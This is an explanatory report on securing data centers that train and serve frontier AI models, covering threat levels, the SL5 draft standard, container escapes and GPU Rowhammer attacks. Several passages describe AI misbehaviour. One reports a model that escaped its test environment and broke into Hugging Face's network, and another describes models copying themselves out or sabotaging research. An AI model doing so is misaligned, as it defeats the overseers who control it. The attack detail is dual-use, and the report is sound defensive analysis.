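# Securing the cloud computing used to train and serve frontier AI models

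## What an AI data center contains and who controls it

An AI data center is a site, or several linked sites, that houses computers for training and running large AI models. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A fast network lets thousands of accelerators work on one job. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Running a trained model to answer requests is called serving, or inference.

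Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, often rent this equipment from a cloud provider. A customer whose work runs on the provider's machines is called a tenant, and other tenants' work may run beside it. A developer that rents therefore keeps its model weights, its most valuable possession, on machines that somebody else configures, repairs and monitors. To judge whether this is secure, one must know where the weights are at each moment and who can access the machines that hold them.

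### From training data to serving

Training begins with raw data, much of it unstructured, such as text, video, audio and PDF files. Operators tend to keep it in object storage, which stores each item as a self-contained unit with its own ID and offers little more than two operations, put and get. Software then cuts the data into tokens, the small units that a model processes. No trained weights exist at this stage, but someone who can change the data can influence what the weights will become.

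During training, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package with the accelerator. This memory also holds the current batch of data and the gradients, which are the corrections the accelerators compute at each step. The largest models do not fit on one accelerator, so software splits the weights among many. An intruder who read one accelerator's memory would get only part of an unfinished model.

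Model weights are much more convenient to steal from a checkpoint than from the accelerators, which hold them only in pieces. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sites so large that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, where one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Training software therefore frequently saves checkpoints, which contain copies of the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. Each checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model", according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. The foundation found that existing security standards do too little to protect the integrity of checkpoints and control access to them, and it recommends treating the places that store them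 as high-privilege systems. That recommendation seems right, since a checkpoint gathers the weights into ordinary files.

How large those files are depends on the number format. Scientific computing mostly uses 32 or 64 bits per number, while AI training has moved to 16 and increasingly to 8, which saves memory and electricity. At 16 bits, a model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte; at 8 bits, half that. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually several times larger because of the extra data for resuming, but the weights alone would fit on one ordinary drive. (Bit length also enters the US export rules for chips, whose measure of chip power, total processing performance or TPP, is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation.)

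After training, the finished weights go into storage, and a copy goes from there to every cluster of machines that serves the model. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how clouds run language models, the weights cross the network and the server's internal links into accelerator memory at start-up, which can take tens of seconds to minutes. Once the weights are loaded, the survey explains, the accelerators must read all of them from memory for every step that generates a token. The weights therefore have to stay in the working memory of every serving cluster while the model is in use, usually unencrypted, and a popular model has many such copies running at once.

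The same memory also holds users' confidential data. To avoid repeating calculations, serving software stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, which can reach tens of gigabytes per session for a long conversation or document.

### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones by function, following a scheme that NIST published in 2024 for high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. A map of the zones shows which machines do what, and which machines an intruder has to pass through to reach something valuable.

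In the computing zone, accelerators prepare data, train models and serve them. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators within a rack, and InfiniBand or Ethernet networks connect the racks. Supercomputers have a similar zone, but AI data centers pack accelerators far more densely, and the newest sites are much larger than the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The density matters for security because of the traffic it creates. A conventional data center concentrates its defenses at the boundary, where firewalls inspect incoming and outgoing traffic. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that ordinary inspection tools cannot match. The Foundation for American Innovation found that these networks lack the inspection points that existing standards rely on.

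The data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and finished weights. Supercomputers rely on parallel file systems, which spread a file over many disks for speed. AI data centers use these too, but they rely mainly on object storage, with faster layers on top for data in current use. They also exchange more data with external systems than supercomputers do. A model may fetch company documents while answering a question, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through other software) may read from and write to external systems.

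Users and administrators enter through the access zone, which checks who they are and what they may do. This zone is where an AI data center differs most from a supercomputer. A supercomputer typically serves researchers with individual accounts, whereas an AI data center may answer requests from the general public. An AI gateway routes those requests, limits their rate and filters their content. Data transfer nodes in the same zone move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites can cap the flow through these nodes. Such an egress limit restricts how much data can leave in a given time, which directly affects transfers of terabyte-sized files.

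The management zone contains the systems administrators use to configure, schedule and monitor everything else. These systems and the accounts that operate them make up the management plane, which has few users, though each can reach nearly everything. One component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on each server that lets administrators restart, update and troubleshoot the server remotely. A BMC works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the server starts and what firmware (low-level software stored in the hardware) it runs. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious firmware. An attacker who takes over the management plane can thus spread from one machine across a whole cluster, so the Foundation for American Innovation would put the management plane in the most protected class of network.

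### What NIST's draft covers

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis on July 27, 2026 as the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239, and took comments until September 25. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning the four zones. A related initiative covers the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff, although the draft also describes supply-chain and insider threats. The program for NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* workshop, held online a few days before the draft appeared, included those wider subjects.

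Private companies may use the draft or ignore it. It describes threats and then gives general recommendations, such as verifying every request regardless of where it comes from and requiring a person's approval before a model goes into production. Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards specific to AI data center security are lacking, and they present their work as a foundation for later guidelines. The draft has no numbered requirements against which an auditor could check a site, so an operator cannot yet claim to comply with it, but that may change. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects the final text to be used in contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

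The later guidelines will draw on a set of security controls for supercomputers that NIST (2026) completed in May. NIST sorts its general catalog of controls into low, moderate and high baselines, according to how much damage a breach would do, and the supercomputer set builds on the moderate baseline. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that AI training sites start from the high baseline. The foundation has the stronger argument for sites that foreign intelligence services want to steal from. The draft leaves the choice of baseline open.

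No revised or final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A list of AI announcements on NIST's website from that time includes none, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the July draft. Separately, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems on November 9, with comments open until December 18. Readers looking for the newer work will find that Tomlinson's part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

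### Who controls what

A developer can obtain computing in four main ways. It can build its own site, put its own machines in a building leased from a third party, rent machines from a large general cloud, or rent them from a smaller provider that specializes in AI chips. The table shows the usual division of control, but any entry can vary by contract. "Host software" means the operating system and the layer above the hardware that starts each tenant's work and keeps it separate from other tenants' work.

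| Arrangement | Building | Firmware | Host software | Accounts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Leased building, developer's machines | Landlord | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Large general cloud | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider runs the account system; developer decides which of its staff get access | Developer |
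| Specialist AI cloud | Provider or its landlord | Provider | Provider, or developer if it rents whole machines | Shared, as in a large cloud | Developer |

The last column is the same in every row, and it is the one most likely to mislead. In the two rented arrangements, the developer decides what happens to the model, but the provider's administrators control the machines it runs on. Even at a developer's own site, the firmware comes from hardware manufacturers, so no arrangement gives the developer complete control. The landlord of a leased building has no account on any server but can still let someone in or cut the power.

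Renting whole machines, an arrangement called bare metal, shifts some control to the tenant. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a tenant with full access to a server may be able to tamper with the firmware that starts it, and the tampering can persist after the tenancy ends.

Tenants also depend on providers to tell them about security flaws. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, writes that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services that require no customer action. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would publish the critical ones, but each company decides which flaws are critical. Brackett also sees a risk in specialist AI clouds, which are newer and may have less mature security operations than the large providers. AI chips are scarce, so a developer may accept weaker security to get them sooner. Brackett's assessment covers specialist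 clouds as a group, so a buyer would have to examine the particular provider.

### Three parties that cannot fully trust one another

When a cloud serves a developer's model to other people, three parties have something to protect. Users want their data and prompts to stay private. The model's owner wants to prevent anyone from copying or altering the weights. The data center's operator has to protect its machines from malicious code, which could come from the users or the model's owner. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma", citing a white paper by Nvidia.

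Each party's natural defense interferes with another's. An operator could look for malicious code by inspecting everything that runs on its machines, but it would then see the users' prompts and the model owner's weights. A model owner could log every request to catch customers who are trying to imitate the model, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend, but the log would itself be a store of private conversations. Users who want to know which software handles their data need evidence from an operator they cannot inspect. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), combined with attestation, are part of the technical answer. A TEE is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret from the rest of the machine during processing, and attestation is signed evidence from a chip of which hardware and software are running.

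The security problem depends on who owns the data center. A developer that runs its model at its own site is both owner and operator, which leaves two parties. The Foundation for American Innovation analyzed only training sites with one owner and one tenant, and warned that the problem gets much more complicated with other forms of ownership and with serving. Its findings therefore apply only partly to a shared cloud. Wiley Rein reads the NIST draft as dividing responsibility among operators, tenants and model owners, with the greater emphasis on operators. That emphasis seems unavoidable because operators control the firmware and host software in a rented cluster.

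### Theft, sabotage, denial of service and misuse

The last step in stealing weights is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the data center. The developer may not notice, because the original stays in place, and later security fixes can't recover the copy. Potential thieves range from amateurs to the intelligence services of major states, and the research organization RAND grades protection against them on a scale from SL1 to SL5. A customer can also imitate a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This yields an approximation of the model, and since no weights leave the data center, an egress limit sized to stop weight theft may not prevent distillation.

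An attacker can sabotage a model without taking any data out, by altering targets such as training data, checkpoints or the weights in memory. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on GPU memory badly degraded a model's accuracy. Investigators may struggle to recognize sabotage because chips also fail on their own. Some defective accelerators pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without any error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. A training run damaged by such a chip may look much the same as one damaged by an attacker.

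Denial of service stops or slows the work. Attackers can flood a model with requests that demand unusually heavy computation, or target the power and cooling. The weights stay safe, but every idle hour of a large cluster is expensive. That expense also complicates the response to other attacks, since an operator that suspects an intruder has to weigh shutting down the cluster against the cost of the lost time.

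A paying customer can misuse a data center's computing without breaking in. The customer has a valid account and uses the computing as the provider intended, but for a harmful or illegal purpose, such as attacking other people's systems. Guo and Tomlinson's list of threats has no separate entry for this misuse, presumably because the victim is outside the data center. The first defense is a know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and, in some schemes, what it will use the computing for. Strong isolation and encryption do not prevent this misuse, and they can hide a harmful customer's work from the provider as effectively as they protect an honest customer's work.

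## Deciding which attackers to defend against

An operator has to decide whom it is defending against before it can sensibly choose defenses. Ordinary good practice keeps most amateurs out of a data center, but keeping out a major state's intelligence service may take different buildings, different chips and much stricter rules for staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asks what protection an organization would probably need if it wanted to secure a particular asset against an attacker of a particular capability. A promise of "industry-leading security" specifies neither the asset nor the attacker, so nobody can check whether the operator has kept it.

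### RAND's attackers and levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and five classes of attacking operation, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). The classes differ in expertise, staff, money, infrastructure and existing access to the target, and each can do everything the classes below it can. A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop the class with the same number.

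| Level | Operations it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
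| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The OC classes describe operations, and a single intelligence service can mount operations of several classes. RAND says the leading state groups can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most. An operator choosing between SL4 and SL5 therefore has to judge how badly a state would want its model compared with everything else that state wants to steal. RAND is also more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart its attackers, whereas systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" theirs.

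SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An operator worried about its own staff, or about a hacker using a staff member's account, needs at least SL3. The scale covers only theft of the weights. RAND left sabotage, denial of service and misuse by customers to other work, so a data center could reach SL3 and still be easy to sabotage.

### How RAND derived the levels

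RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Many are covered in any company's security training, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking employees out of their passwords. Others include bribery, compromised suppliers, eavesdropping on signals that leak from equipment and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the site. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret.

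The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. These scores helped determine the security level at which each defense first appears. If an attack scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4, for example, defenses against it first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 but are feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that has only dealt with criminals may never have thought about them. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of defenses over several rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping defenses in case one fails.

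The numbers are therefore a summary of expert opinion. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of the views it heard, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of figures. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. An operator can use the lower levels almost as a checklist, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed proposals.

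RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so no auditor can certify that a site "is SL3". A high average across the nine categories of attack vector would also mean little, because strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can steal them despite excellent security everywhere else.

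### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level of RAND's security scale into specific requirements. About 100 people are involved in its technical work, including security engineers from frontier AI developers, government specialists and data center companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the first draft, version 0.1.

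The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use state infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades. The draft's main case is a developer close to fully automating its AI research. It argues that, at that point, more and more of a model's value comes from the research it does inside the company, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal it or hold it back.

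Besides the weights, the draft's protections cover research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, as well as the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the data center as a kind of insider threat, though version 0.1 has no measures specific to them.

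The task force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into future chips, because no company could add these in six months. It leaves out many ordinary controls that need less preparation, so a company that met everything in version 0.1 would still have most of an existing high-security standard to implement.

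The task force's schedule may be too slow for its purpose. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right and the task force finishes in 2029, the most valuable models will have run for about a year on less secure systems.

### Commitments and tested results

Several frontier developers have policies that tie security to a model's capabilities, and some now refer to particular types of attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had strengthened security for Claude Opus 4 to resist sophisticated attackers without state backing, but that state operations specifically targeting the company were out of scope. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equivalent to SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers, though it said the benefit would depend on other developers doing the same. Companies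 revise these policies often, so a customer should ask for the current text.

These statements describe companies' goals and the measures they say they have taken. An employee's participation in the SL5 Task Force does not commit a company to build anything either. The task force thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, several members of Anthropic's staff and the security chief of the cloud company Fluidstack, but Thiergart and colleagues note that being on the list does not imply endorsement.

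An operator can test its defenses by having someone with stated skills, access and time try to steal the weights, then publishing what happened. RAND's SL4 list includes both automated and manual attempts of this kind. No frontier developer or large cloud provider seems to have published a test showing that it meets SL4 or SL5. Providers more often cite certification under general security standards. This has some value, but compliance with FedRAMP High, a set of US government requirements for sensitive cloud services, is only one of dozens of items on the SL4 list.

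Outside estimates are rough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already be taking the measures for the lower security levels. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" for anyone. Despite its pessimistic title, an older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, described how Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen in two years. Somewhere around SL2 or SL3 therefore seems a fair guess for a well-run developer. There is even less evidence about cloud providers, and a customer would do better to ask a provider which attackers it has planned for and who has tried to break in.

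### The record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. None seems to have become public between then and early December 2026.

This finding needs careful interpretation because frontier weights have leaked. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that leaked irretrievably, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In both cases, people outside the company already had the weights, and the leak apparently began with their copies. The leaks are consistent with the finding if "theft" means breaking in. That distinction is less reassuring for an operator, since a leaked copy is as useful to an attacker as a stolen one.

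The closest recent case to the theft of a frontier model is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an AI model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the company's production network. That is alarming for anyone who stores model weights, but no frontier developer's model is known to have been stolen.

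The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence that none occurred when thefts are more likely to become public. As an illustration, a defender might initially think there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of attacker stole a model last year. If such attackers nearly always publish or sell what they take, so that 90% of thefts would become public, a year without news should lower that estimate to about 4%. If only 10% of thefts would become public, the estimate should fall only to about 28%.

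States belong in the second group because a spy service gains by keeping its thefts secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. The public record is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not been posting frontier weights online, but very weak evidence that states have not stolen them. The lack of known state thefts does not prove that secret ones have happened, but an operator cannot use it to argue that SL3 is enough against an intelligence service, which also may not yet have made a serious attempt.

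### How AI changes the cost of an attack

RAND classifies attackers by their people, skill and money, and capable AI models change how much skill a given sum can buy. The best measurement of this change so far is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). The institute asked three OpenAI models to compromise Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The models had no human help, and the institute had not planted a weak route for them to find, though it had done so in earlier networks.

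| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title are the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

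Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and contained no cloud systems, which matters a lot when applying the result to an AI data center. Other conditions worked against the models, which had no login credentials or internet access. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

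The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what a thief might gain, not what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train its refusals away. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. This is its highest rating, for models that can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. A thief could therefore use the weights of such a model to attack other targets.

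In a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular found that the model succeeded in all the simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is some comfort to defenders that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%) and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Active monitoring would probably have stopped some of the runs in Zero Energy, where there were no defenders to evade, but neither test shows how many.

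These results matter most for the least capable attackers on RAND's scale. RAND had already warned against estimating an attack's cost as if it were developed from scratch, since states reuse tools they have built. A capable model with its safeguards off offers a similar saving to criminals and amateurs, who can now carry out a kind of network intrusion for a few hundred dollars that used to need a skilled team. The model does not directly give them an accomplice inside the data center or a compromised chip factory, which are among the things that distinguish OC4 and OC5. Operators should therefore expect more attackers with OC3's digital skills, and a site that has planned only for OC2 has lost much of its safety margin.

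AI cyber capability is also improving quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have surpassed that projection. A data center takes years to plan and build, so its protection target needs several reviews before it opens.

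### Choosing a target for two models

A cloud provider might have two customers. One serves an older model to the public, and the other uses a new, still secret model to automate its own AI research.

The provider should find out what a thief would gain from the older model, which may be very little if comparable models are free to download. In 2026, the AI Security Institute found that these open-weight models trailed closed models on narrow cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps in capability. A state is unlikely to use one of its top-priority operations to steal a model that it can nearly match for free, but criminals or an employee with a grudge may still try. SL3 is a reasonable target because SL2 would not protect against the employee.

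A model's age alone does not justify this choice. GPT-6 Astra already has a successor, but it solved Zero Energy in every completed run. If the older model had that sort of ability and no open equivalent, the provider would have good reason to aim for SL4.

The SL5 Task Force is writing its standard for models almost exactly like the research model, while Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for a similar capability. The choice between them depends on whether a leading state would make stealing this model one of its few top priorities. Because the model could speed up a rival's entire AI program, it seems safer to assume that one would and to plan for SL5. The provider cannot offer SL5 today, but it could aim for SL4 now and order the buildings and hardware that take longest to get. It could also agree with the customer to keep the model off public services and make as few copies as possible until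 the protection improves.

Besides its weights, this customer needs to protect the new research methods its model will produce. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. They treat insights as a separate asset with its own security levels, so a company can choose a higher or lower level for them than for its weights. A customer whose main product is research would be unwise to choose a much lower one.

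If both customers' machines share a management plane, an attacker who gets in through the SL3 side may be able to reach the research model. The provider therefore has to separate the management systems or protect all of them at the higher level, and should include that cost when deciding whether to host the research model.

### Whether SL5 is attainable

Sceptics can cite RAND itself, which judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of its experts thought that no system would significantly hinder such an attacker. Trying to keep one out would also be burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research insights at the top two levels would involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.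 A company that accepted all this could lose its best people, or its lead, to a competitor that did not, and the state might still get in.

The reply is that "currently not possible" described the products available in mid-2024. RAND deliberately left out measures that would require novel research, so the obstacle to its version of SL5 is mostly engineering and money. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* now provides a design for purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. The task force asks companies to prepare the option and to use it only for models above a certain capability. Incomplete protection still has value, because a state that could have stolen the weights with a routine operation must instead use one of its few top-priority operations.

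This reply is convincing for a model used only for its developer's own research, where isolation from the internet is inconvenient but feasible. It is much weaker for a model that serves millions of customers and needs frequent updates. In both cases, staff are a problem that a company cannot solve by spending more on its data center. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any private company can vet its employees well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

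## Keeping customers apart on shared machines

Clouds are cheaper than owning the hardware because customers share machines. Sharing also means that another customer on the same machine may be an attacker with a valid account. The damage an attacker can do depends on which barrier fails. Someone who breaks out of a container usually gains access to the rest of that server, while a mistake in partitioning the network can expose a whole cluster.

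### The barriers and their costs

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it as a separate group of processes with its own view of files and network connections. All containers on a server share one kernel, the core of the operating system, while each virtual machine (VM) has its own. A hypervisor beneath the VMs divides the hardware among them and exposes much less to attackers than a full kernel does.

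| Barrier | What it separates | Cost | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Programs that share one kernel | Almost no speed; many tenants can fill one server | The host and every container on it |
| Virtual machine | Whole operating systems | Some speed and memory; a GPU assigned to one VM may sit idle | The hypervisor and the other VMs on the server |
| Whole-server rental | Tenants' software, by server | No speed; all the unused capacity is wasted | The firmware, and through it the next tenant |
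| Network partition | Traffic between tenants' machines | Little speed; careful configuration | Machines across the cluster |
| Storage permissions | Files and volumes | Little speed; upkeep of the access rules | Datasets, checkpoints and finished weights |

Renting a whole server can be very wasteful for a small customer. One that needs two GPUs and rents a server with eight leaves three quarters of them idle. The network and storage also remain shared, so a tenant with its own servers still depends on the items in the last two rows of the table, which are the hardest for it to inspect.

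### Escapes through accelerator software

A container needs extra software to use a GPU. On Nvidia hardware, this is usually the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which runs with high privileges on the host while it sets up the container. A flaw in the toolkit can therefore give whoever supplied the container control of the host. Serious flaws became public in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

The 2024 flaw was a race condition, in which an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, a specially made container image could access the host's files if the toolkit ran in its default configuration.

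The security company Wiz discovered the 2025 flaw and named it NVIDIAScape. It scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could gain full administrator (root) access to the host with an image built from three lines of instructions. The attacker did not need a server exposed to the internet. Dataconomy's *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (2025) explains that a malicious image could also arrive through a compromised supplier or a deceived employee.

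The 2026 flaw is another race condition. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected, with possible consequences including running the attacker's code and tampering with data. Version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw. In November 2025, researchers also disclosed three flaws in runc, the program that Docker and Kubernetes use by default to start containers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) says they allowed full breakouts.

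Wiz concluded that nobody should use containers as the only barrier between tenants. In remarks quoted by SC Media, its researchers advised designers to assume that a vulnerability exists and to add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. But Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* describes an attempted escape through a vulnerable kernel that failed on a well-configured container platform. Red Hat sells such a platform, but the result is plausible. Red Hat also admits that most teams do not know whether their own configuration is good enough until somebody attacks it.

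Good configuration clearly helps, but a tenant cannot check the provider's configuration from inside a container. The tenant's safety also depends on how fast the provider installs updates, because a new way to escape from containers is found every year. Containers alone seem adequate for separating one customer's own programs, but not for separating customers who have no reason to trust each other.

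### Flipping bits in a neighbor's memory

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in tightly packed rows. If a program accesses one row enough times in quick succession, charge leaks from the rows beside it and some of their bits flip. This effect, known as Rowhammer, can change data that the program has no permission to touch. It has been known in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and researchers at the University of Toronto have now shown it on graphics cards in three experiments.

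Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that some clouds rent out. The attacker and the victim took turns on the card, as they would if a provider shared a GPU by time slices. Error correction, which repairs damaged bits, was off. The team found eight bits it could flip in the four memory banks it tested.

It then used four of these bits against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The researchers made 50 attempts per model for each bit, moving the model in memory so that the bit fell in a different weight each time. For two of the bits, the table shows the lowest percentage of images whose top-ranked label was correct across the 50 attempts.

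| Model | Before the attack | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in a lower bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

The number format explains the difference between the last two columns. A 16-bit weight uses five bits for its exponent, and the highest of them is worth 16. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that follow. A flip in the lower bits changes the weight only slightly.

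Taking the worst of 50 attempts does not exaggerate the danger much, because with one of the two exponent bits, eight attempts were enough for an average relative loss of more than 99%. However, the models are old and tiny next to a frontier language model, so the size of the loss may not be the same for frontier models. The attack also did little to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of that format.

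An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can steal data as well as damage a model. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data sits in memory. Their attacking program corrupted its own table and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. They extracted language-model weights and cryptographic keys. They also changed one instruction in an Nvidia math library, which cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without altering any weights.

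The attack then gained root access to the host from the GPU, even with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. This matters even to customers who rent whole machines, because an untrusted program they run on their own GPU could take over the server.

Both experiments relied on error correction being off. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% in GPUHammer's measurements, and it uses about 6.5% of the card's memory. Some providers evidently prefer to avoid these drawbacks, since GPUBreach found two clouds that rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

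Nvidia advised switching on error correction, which stopped every GPU attack known at the time. In August 2026, the Toronto group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that this was no longer enough. They tested four cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) and, with error correction off, flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the first experiment. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it can wrongly report a block with three as repaired. At the new rate, some blocks have two or three wrong bits.

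With error correction on, an A6000 suffered about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use these errors to keep a cloud server out of use for about 5.5 hours a day. They also gained root access to the host in an attack that took less than two minutes, after roughly four days of preparation. They could test error correction only on their own A6000 because the provider of the other three cards did not let customers turn it on.

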